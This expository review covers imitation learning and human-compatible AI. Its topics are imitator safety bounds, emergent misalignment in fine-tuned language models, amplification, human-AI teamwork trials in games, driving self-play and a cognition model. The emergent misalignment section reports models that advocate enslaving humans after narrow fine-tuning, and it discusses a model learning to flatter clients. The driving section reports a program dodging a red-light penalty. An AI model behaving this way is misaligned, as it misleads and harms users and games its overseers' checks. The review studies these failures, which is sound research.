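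In their toy example, an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, or on about 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

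The guarantees are far weaker than this performance. The limit on unlikely events tightens so slowly that it is almost never informative. A very favourable case would have only two possible actions, a starting probability of one half for the correct model, and a rule that ignores models with less than a hundredth of the combined weight of those at least as probable. Even then, the theorem's formula gives a limit below 100 per cent only for events that the person would cause less than once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. The result shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but it can't be used to certify that a real system is safe.

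The theorem also assumes that the correct model of the person is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The imitator asks for help only when its models disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, it acts with confidence, much as KataGo still estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent while its stones were being surrounded.

### The gap between behaviour and motive

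Even a perfect match on the recorded situations would not show what the system is aiming at. Training gives the same penalty to any two networks that assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions, however they compute those probabilities.

A network could be trained on the letters of a financial adviser who always tells clients the truth, and whose clients have so far been glad to hear it. It might learn to write what is true or to write what clients like to hear, and either rule would reproduce the letters perfectly. The rules would produce different letters only when the truth was unwelcome, and the training data contain no such case. Inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour is difficult for a similar reason, since many different preferences fit the same behaviour.

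Training on rewards has the same problem. If the adviser's firm rewarded the network for accurate letters, but checked them only while clients were happy with the truth, both networks would receive the full reward. A reward function scores only a system's behaviour, so even a correct one is not enough to give the trained system the corresponding aim. Inferring goals does have one advantage here. If a system keeps an explicit estimate of the goal and uses it to plan each action, as the Minecraft assistant does, its developers can inspect that estimate, although it still comes from a network that learned from examples.

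So the mathematics allows many aims to fit the same training. Which of them a network tends to learn is a question for experiments.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models are the largest test of imitation so far, because most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote. Developers then *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

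Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four publicly available models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and a second copy on sound advice in the same field. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored under 30 for alignment and over 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count.

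| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Sound advice, highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning can make larger models misaligned too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

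This kind of fine-tuning is imitation learning, since the model learns to predict the answers in the examples. The examples contained bad advice in one field and did not determine how the model should answer questions on other subjects. A model that had learned only to give bad medical advice would fit them as well as one that had become harmful in general. The models did not become consistently harmful, since between 65 and 83 per cent of the answers were not misaligned.

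### Competing explanations

One explanation is that a model trained on human text learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning it on harmful examples makes the unpleasant ones more prominent. Vetter and colleagues tested this by breaking the models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable themes. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" personas, and weakened those linked to refusals and to the model's identity as an assistant.

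The researchers then altered individual features. When they strengthened one such persona feature in the Gemma 3 model trained on sound advice, 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a higher rate than any of the harmful fine-tuning had produced. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model cut its rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that some features can cause the behaviour, but only a fifth of the candidates the researchers picked did so.

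Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They ran 822 real chatbot prompts through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far the resulting internal activity was from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. For answers given before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

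The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

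When Li and colleagues kept the content of the examples but changed the format, for instance by presenting advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also looked for a single internal direction that separates misaligned models from normal ones. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

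The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest. Vetter and colleagues found several harmful features. In Gemma 2, three of them each produced a different kind of misaligned answer to the same question, from demands for worship to strict rules about gender. Different training data could strengthen different features, and each feature might have more influence on questions similar to the training examples. That would explain both Li's distances and the results of Vetter's interventions. The evidence counts against a complete change of character but is compatible with a partial one.

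Other researchers doubt that the measurements are stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. With length held equal, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and describes the cause of the broad effect as unresolved. Exact percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The contrast between harmful and sound advice in the table is more reliable evidence, because the same judge scored both.

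Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The first result is reassuring for those who want to copy people. Training a model on stories about villains evidently has a different effect from training it to answer as one. This fits Li's finding about format, though the wording of machine-written text may also play a part.

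Training on rewards can cause the same problem as imitation. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies in which emergent misalignment arose from training on faulty or even seemingly harmless rewards. The experiments do not reveal a hidden aim, since an answer that praises domination could come from a model that pursues domination or from one that predicts what a certain character would write. But they do undermine the hope that a system which matches its examples has learned what the people who wrote them intended.

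### Amplification

Even a perfect copy of one person can outdo that person only by working faster or longer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification* to get past this limit without writing a reward function. The method builds up answers to hard problems from answers to easier ones.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a training method based purely on imitation. A model first learns to answer questions as a person would. The person then answers harder questions with the model's help, and the model learns to imitate the person and model together. The improved model then helps the person in the next round.

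Suppose someone has to decide whether a contract of several thousand pages is safe to sign. They could ask the model about ten parts of it and combine the answers. Once the model has learned to imitate that procedure, the person can ask it ten questions, and each answer replaces ten smaller ones. After three rounds, one answer replaces 1,000 small ones. In theory, the person would have done every small step the same way, so the first premise of the argument for imitation needs to hold only for easy questions.

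AlphaZero improves in a similar way. Its search combines many quick judgements into a better one, and its network learns to predict the search's result. But the rules of the game determine who won, and training on that outcome corrects AlphaZero's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues use no external reward function, so a misunderstanding that the person and the model share can pass from one round to the next.

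Small errors may therefore add up. If each of the 1,000 answers is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the conclusion depends on all of them, it will be sound only 37 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise that to 99.7 per cent, provided the mistakes were independent. But copies of the same model tend to misunderstand a question in the same way, and repetition doesn't help when they do. A better remedy is to split the problem in several ways and compare the results, though a person has to notice when the results disagree.

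Each small step may also be acceptable even if the combination is not. A decent person might agree to list a building's exits, look up when the guards change shifts, or work out the quickest route to the motorway. Someone who saw all three requests together would recognise a plan for a robbery. To keep the person's values as well as their skills, the procedure has to pass enough context down with each question, but more context makes the questions harder to answer.

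*An overview of 11 proposals* adds a step in which the person, with the model's help, checks the model whenever it changes. This could catch a model whose aims differ from the person's, but the model helping with the check may have the same fault. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic problems, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently. Such problems have definite answers, so success on them provides little evidence about whether a person's judgement of what is acceptable is preserved when tasks are repeatedly split up and the answers combined.

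## Whether people play and work better with human-like systems

A system that copies people's behaviour may not copy their values, but acting in familiar ways could still make it a better partner or opponent. Only trials with people can show whether it does. Hamade and colleagues tested their skill-compatible chess agents with simulated partners. These partners don't get annoyed or work out a teammate's odd habits, and they resemble people only as closely as the models behind them do.

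Some of the systems in these trials act as people would. Others practise with a model that imitates a person and learn whatever works best alongside it, which may be something no person would do.

### Practising with a model of a person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why a program that beats people may still be a poor teammate. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In one of their examples, a program chooses the option that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the program chooses an option worth 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner errs and they get 1 point, the worst possible result. A program trained through self-play, with copies of itself as partners, never learns to allow for such errors.

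The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, each difficult in a different way. In one, the cooks move around a ring and collide unless they go in the same direction.

One agent trained by self-play. Another trained in a population of programs, in which altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. A third began with self-play and gradually switched to practising with a model of a person, which the researchers made by behavioural cloning from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

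Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Teams scored significantly more with the agent that had practised with the human model. It did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, its teams also outscored pairs of people.

The advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated people, perhaps because real people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was in the way. Participants could learn to step aside, which the simulated people could not do. The trial compared only scores, so it's unknown which agent participants preferred to work with.

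An agent that imitated people was tested only in simulation. It usually scored higher than the self-play agents but lower than the agent trained with a model of human play, so the most human-like agent was usually not the best partner.

### Practising with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with a model cloned from human play helped agents only by exposing them to more varied situations, because such a model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner. Its resemblance to people would then be irrelevant. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population of agents should have had the same benefit and did not.

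In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) made a much stronger case for variety with a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Agents trained separately can settle on different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring. The researchers kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

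They then trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners were no longer learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them. In the earlier population method, by contrast, all the agents learn together and tend to end up playing the same way.

In the trial, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents in the five kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. They earned ten cents for each dish served.

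Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any of the alternatives, and people preferred it to each of them. Its lead over the agent that had practised with a human model was clear in dishes delivered (p < 0.001) but only just significant in preference (p = 0.047).

Keeping the less skilled partners was essential. An agent trained only with the 32 fully trained partners did much worse with people. In tests with a simulated person, it delivered 4.7 dishes per game, while the agent trained with all three versions of each partner delivered 10.6. An agent trained with the three versions of just four partners delivered 8.4, so a few partners at different skill levels helped more than many fully trained ones.

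A likely reason is that people in the trial often stood still. Fully trained self-play partners rarely do, so an agent trained only with them is unprepared for it. Self-play agents also tended to use a single cooking pot, whereas people used both. The agent trained with varied partners divided its work between the pots about as evenly as people did, without ever learning from human games. Practice with a wide range of partners can therefore produce some human-like behaviour.

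Human data may still be useful. The human model in this comparison learned from only two or three games per kitchen, and there was one such model against 96 other partners. People also significantly preferred the agent that had practised with the human model to the agent trained in a population, although teams delivered about as many dishes with either.

Varied practice partners also help only if they cover what people want to do. In *Fictitious Co-Play*, an agent practises with a pool of partners that all pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which someone dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, whose practice partners had not cared which soup they made, ignored the person's choice and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

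*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions, in a smaller trial with 25 people. In the ring kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The researchers asked whether CoMeDi had found one particularly human-like convention or had learned to handle more situations. In 2,349 of 5,000 recorded situations, one convention was more likely than all the others combined. The rest didn't point clearly to any convention, so this count doesn't show which explanation is right.

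### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to stack cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and they may communicate only through a few kinds of hint, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. Playing well therefore depends heavily on shared conventions about what hints mean. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that trained together and learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would guess.

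In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play one series of games with a learned agent and another with a bot that followed hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which was which. The learned agent was advanced and had been trained to play well with teammates it had never met.

Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference in the scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

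This looks like a preference for human-like play, but it could also be a preference for consistency. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) explains that the designers of rule-based Hanabi agents try to follow human conventions. Bots with fixed rules are consistent too, and the comparison can't show which quality people liked. The bots played less well with people than people did with each other. The same paper reports that the best average score for a rule-based agent with human partners was 15 points, while pairs of people on a popular Hanabi site averaged 17.

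In a larger trial, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people to find measurable features that make people like an AI partner. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked their partner. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated programs, and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card it knew it could play.

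Some of these correlations could be accidental, because the researchers considered 11 measures and only eight agents, one of which played at random. They also had to leave out agents that imitate people, because the developers had not released them. The largest Hanabi trial covered here therefore can't show whether people would prefer an imitator.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a design better suited to that question. Each of 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent that had practised with the rule-based one. The study used these games to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, which would let later trials measure more than points and preference.

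### Diplomacy with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus, their human-anchored agent, in a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six human players and one program. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. They earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to gang up on it.

Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus that differed in how closely their training tied them to human play. The third, BRBot, had learned the best reply to a network that imitates people, and the fourth, DORA, had learned by self-play alone. Each player's share of the points depends on the square of the number of supply centres they hold, and an even split would give each player 14.3 per cent.

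| Player | Average share of points | Rank by Elo, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (closer to human play) | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus had higher averages than everyone who played more than two games. But Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot is less than one standard error of the difference, while its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors. The tournament is good evidence that a program needs human data to do well in this game, but it can't show which way of using the data is best.

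The results also don't show that people did better with a human-like program. The seven players' shares always add up to 100 per cent, so when a program scores more, the other players score less in total. The six people averaged about 12.2 per cent each in games with Diplodocus-High and about 14.5 per cent in games with DORA. An expert who reviewed the games said playing with DORA would be fun because its presence would improve the expert's own chances of winning outright.

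Three experts each reviewed 28 games, seven by each program, without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, as the most human-like and as the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" while another called it "very weak".

The first expert found Diplodocus-High the most human-like, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but wanted to work with it least because it seemed to care only about itself. DORA, by contrast, offered support to other players but misjudged how they would respond and did not allow for their wish for revenge. The expert formed these opinions by reading game records. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how the people who played against the programs felt about them.

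Negotiation is central to the full game of Diplomacy. Cicero, presented in *Science* in 2022, plays that version and exchanges written messages with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues found in 2024 that its strength lay more in strategy than in persuasion or cooperation. A program can therefore win without being an especially good ally, so its score alone doesn't measure how well it cooperates.

### Allie, a chess opponent that imitates thinking time

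A sparring partner, unlike a teammate, should be about as strong as the player and lose in believable ways. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a transformer built for this purpose. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, the way a language model processes a sequence of words. It learned from 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022.

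Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. It treats resignation as a possible move. In tests on recorded games, it resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1 per cent of the others. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70.

Allie searches more in positions where it predicts that people would think longer. The number of simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50 per move. The search relies only on what Allie has learned from human games, not on a chess engine.

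The researchers put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with a set of Maia models. Players who faced Maia got the model closest to their own rating. In total, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against the five systems. The researchers grouped the players into 200-point rating bands, estimated how strongly each system had played against each band, and compared that with the band's average rating. The table shows the results in Elo points.

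| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, always its top choice for a 2500-rated player | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search by thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

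A 49-point gap means that one side would expect to score about 57 per cent instead of 50. Some of the gap may be due to chance. If the games were spread evenly, each system played fewer than 200 games in each band, and even a perfectly matched opponent would then show an average gap of roughly 20 points.

Search made the biggest difference against strong players. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie played at a rating of about 2136 without search and 2528 with search by thinking time. Its accuracy at predicting human moves rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. Two systems can therefore predict human moves about equally well and still differ by almost 400 points in strength.

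Setting the amount of search by human thinking time also did better than a constant 50 simulations, with the same average amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that human-like reasoning at critical moments helps a program reach expert level. A simpler explanation is that any program does better by searching longer in difficult positions, and human thinking time is a convenient sign of difficulty. The trial did not include a version that used another measure of difficulty, which would help decide between these explanations.

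In an optional survey after each game, 28.9 per cent of those who had played Allie strongly agreed that it was human-like, compared with 24.8 per cent for Maia. The difference in enjoyment was larger, with 38.6 per cent strongly agreeing that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5 per cent for Maia. Since players found Allie only slightly more human-like, something else may have contributed to their enjoyment, such as a more even game or realistic pauses.

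These answers came from people who chose to respond and who knew they were playing a program. Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person. The survey also didn't compare Allie with a conventional engine weakened to the same level, the opponent that human-like programs are meant to replace.

Players' comments reveal faults that don't show up in the averages. One player rated 1640 praised Allie for resigning exactly when a person would and for seeming to lose heart as its position got worse. But another, rated 2038, saw it give away a piece for no visible reason, and several complained about blunders late in the game, even though Allie predicts human moves most accurately near the end. A program can predict most of those moves correctly and still seem unlike a human because of one inexplicable mistake.

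### Human data or variety

The table compares the outcomes. Each row gives the result for the system named first.

| Trial | Comparison | Score | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, 60 people | Practice with a human model, against self-play | Higher | Not compared |
| Overcooked, 114 people | Practice with a human model, against training in a population | No clear difference | Higher |
| Overcooked, 114 people | Practice with varied partners, against practice with a human model | Higher | Slightly higher |
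| Hanabi (2021) | Rule-based agent, against a learned one | No clear difference | Higher |
| Diplomacy, 62 people | Anchor to human play, against self-play | Higher for the program | Higher among three experts |
| Chess, 2,412 people | Allie with search by thinking time, against Maia | Closer to an even match | Higher for Allie overall |

Self-play alone prepares AI systems poorly for working with people, and training with human data or varied partners works better. In the game Overcooked, training with varied partners worked better than training with a single rough model of a person. Bakhtin and colleagues object that methods without human data have succeeded only in simplified settings, and that nobody has shown them to be competitive with people in large games that require cooperation.

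The number of possible conventions may explain why the results differ between games. Suppose partners in a game must agree on five matters, each with two equally good answers. That gives 32 possible combinations, and a pool of 32 partners with random habits has a 64 per cent chance of including the one that people use. With ten such matters there are 1,024 combinations, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty if an agent can learn each convention separately. Still, Strouse and colleagues also expect that complex games could need an unrealistically large pool. A few human games would show directly which conventions people use.

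Nobody has yet separated the two explanations cleanly. A trial could do so by comparing four agents that practised with one self-play partner, many self-play partners, one human model, or many human models that differ in skill and style. Strouse and colleagues tested versions of the first three with people. For the fourth, they cite only a study with simulated partners, in which practice with several human models made agents more robust. If many human models worked no better than many self-play partners, the partners' resemblance to people would matter little in that game.

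How much people like a partner needs to be measured separately from the score, because the two often differ. People may value a partner whose actions they can predict, even if another would earn them as many points. This could matter in practice, since people may stop using a system they dislike or distrust. These trials may also give too much weight to first impressions. The Overcooked games in Strouse's study lasted a minute each, which favours partners that are easy to work with immediately. Over weeks, people might get used to a strange but capable partner, as some of Carroll's participants began to do.

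None of these trials tested whether people became better players, so there is still no direct evidence that a human-like opponent is good practice, which was one of the main reasons for building Maia and Allie. A trial could randomly assign players to practise for several weeks against a human-like program or an ordinary engine weakened to the same rating, then compare their results against people. If changes in rating typically varied by 100 points from person to person, about 175 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 30 points. Allie attracted nearly seven times that total number of players in a few weeks.

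## Whether the findings from games hold for language models and driving

People may get used to a strange but capable partner over weeks of play, but a driver usually meets another car once, for a few seconds. The two drivers have to rely on conventions they already share, such as which side of the road to use and how much room to leave. Driving is therefore closer to Diplomacy than to chess. Researchers also have large sets of recorded driving and fast simulators, so they could try anchored self-play for driving, as others had in games.

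### Thirty minutes of human driving

A program that learns to drive only among copies of itself has no reason to prefer the left or the right side of the road. It may also drive closer to other cars than people find comfortable, because it can count on them to react as it would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent these problems using just 30 minutes of human driving data. They trained an anchor by behavioural cloning on 200 nine-second scenes from a public dataset of the self-driving company Waymo. Other programs then learned by self-play, with a small penalty for departing from the anchor. The penalty was KL(τ ‖ π), where τ is the anchor's policy and π is the learning program's. This is the same order that tree search uses, and it makes the penalty largest when a program rules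 out what people would do.

The researchers tested the results on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the program drove every car. In the other, the program drove one car while the rest followed their recorded human paths.

| Program | Goals reached, among copies | Collisions, among copies | Goals reached, among recorded drivers | Collisions, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
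| Self-play, no anchor | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, anchored | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
| Anchored, trained among recorded drivers | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |

The anchor made little difference to how many goals the self-play program reached among copies of itself, but it nearly halved collisions among recorded drivers. This matches the pattern in Diplomacy, where DORA played well only with itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky stress that self-play reached more goals, but the last row complicates the case for it, because the program trained among recorded drivers collided with those drivers less often.

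A recorded driver is a poor substitute for a person. It follows its path even if another car is in the way, so some collisions are unavoidable. It can't brake to avoid an accident or misread an odd manoeuvre as a person might, whereas the participants in Overcooked learned to step aside for a stubborn partner.

The reward also differs from those in games. The rules of chess define winning completely, but here a program earned 1 for reaching its destination and nothing for keeping its distance or obeying traffic rules. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left these out so that the program would learn them from the human data. They admit it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for the missing parts of a reward.

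### What more data and practice add

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with about 63 years of simulated driving and varied the amount of human data. They also penalised collisions and leaving the road. The table shows how often each program failed when driving among recorded drivers. A collision counts as "at fault" if the program's car caused it.

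| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The smallest useful amount of human data, 30 minutes, changed how the program failed more than how often it failed. At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, to fewer than an imitation model caused with 2,500 times as much data, but the program left the road more than twice as often as it did without human data. All collisions and departures from the road together came to 3.3 per cent without human data and 3.4 per cent with 30 minutes. This total fell clearly only with three hours or more.

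That change still matters, because the remaining collisions were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, was 23.3 per cent without an anchor and 2.0 per cent with one. The anchored program also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the unanchored one. Discounting later rewards makes a program hurry even if nobody asked it to. People want to arrive on time but don't drive as fast as they can, and the anchored program learned much of this from half an hour of recordings.

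These studies measure resemblance to people with a realism score from a Waymo competition. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that a program drives each scene several times, and the score reflects how likely the recorded human behaviour is given the spread of its attempts. The score covers speed and acceleration, distance from other road users, and position on the road. Thirty minutes of data raised it from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. The imitation model scored 0.755 but crashed more, so, as in Overcooked, the most human-like driver was not the best partner.

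The score can also penalise good driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise makes the human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A program trained on rewards avoided the edge in every attempt and scored lower on realism as a result.

### Writing the conventions down

Programs can learn driving conventions from recordings of humans, or a designer who knows the conventions can write them into the simulator. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach further than Cornelisse and Vinitsky did, using a large imitation model as the anchor. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) took the second and trained its programs without human driving data. They practised on real road maps among hand-written characters such as jaywalkers and crashed cars, with penalties for breaking traffic rules. Both papers come from the company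 Applied Intuition and share several authors. The table gives the results that Wu and colleagues list for cars on the same scenes.

| Program | Source of conventions | Realism | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Imitation of the full dataset | 0.766 | 0.060 |
| Plain self-play | None | 0.710 | 0.038 |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method | Small anchor | 0.716 | 0.044 |
| SPACeR | Large anchor | 0.741 | 0.036 |
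| TerraZero | Written rules and characters | 0.740 | 0.006 |

For cars, written rules did as well as a large anchor on realism and much better on collisions. However, TerraZero's best attempts strayed an average of 6.1 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 4.1 metres for SPACeR. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored higher, at 0.729 to TerraZero's 0.688. One explanation is that traffic law has many rules about how cars should move but few about how people walk.

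Relying on rules fails when the designer forgets one or words it badly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving programs by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. They penalised crossing the line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane that enters the junction. In 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the program had swerved into the oncoming lane and driven round the line. Most of the other violations occurred because the training and test simulators used different criteria for when a car has entered the junction.

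The researchers had set no reward for giving way at a junction or a crossing. In 63 scenes where two cars would otherwise have met, none collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. Hiding the stop lines from the program changed the outcome in only one scene. The program had learned some method of its own for deciding which car goes first, which a human driver on the main road would not expect. The cars stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing.

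These networks were small. Gigaflow, a system about ten times larger, rarely ran red lights even though its rewards were apparently similar, so scale may fix some of this. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way, so they can't add the missing reward. They suggest learning such behaviour from people. Human data seems most valuable for conventions that people follow easily but can't define.

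### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Chess models predict one kind of decision. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict choices in any psychology experiment that can be written out in words. They collected more than ten million choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on them to create Centaur. They trained it to predict only the words that recorded a participant's response, so this was behavioural cloning, as with Maia.

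When tested on participants it had not trained on, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made. Llama before fine-tuning gave 56 per cent, and models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments gave 57 per cent. The average prediction penalties, where lower is better, were 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

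The harder tests changed the experiment itself. One took a well-known task with a story about spaceships and changed the story to one about magic carpets. Another offered three options, whereas the closest training task had two. A third used logic problems, which the training data did not include.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
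| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Lower scores are better, and Centaur had the lowest in every comparison. Its score on the logic problems is still high. A model that gave each of five answers equal probability would score 1.61.

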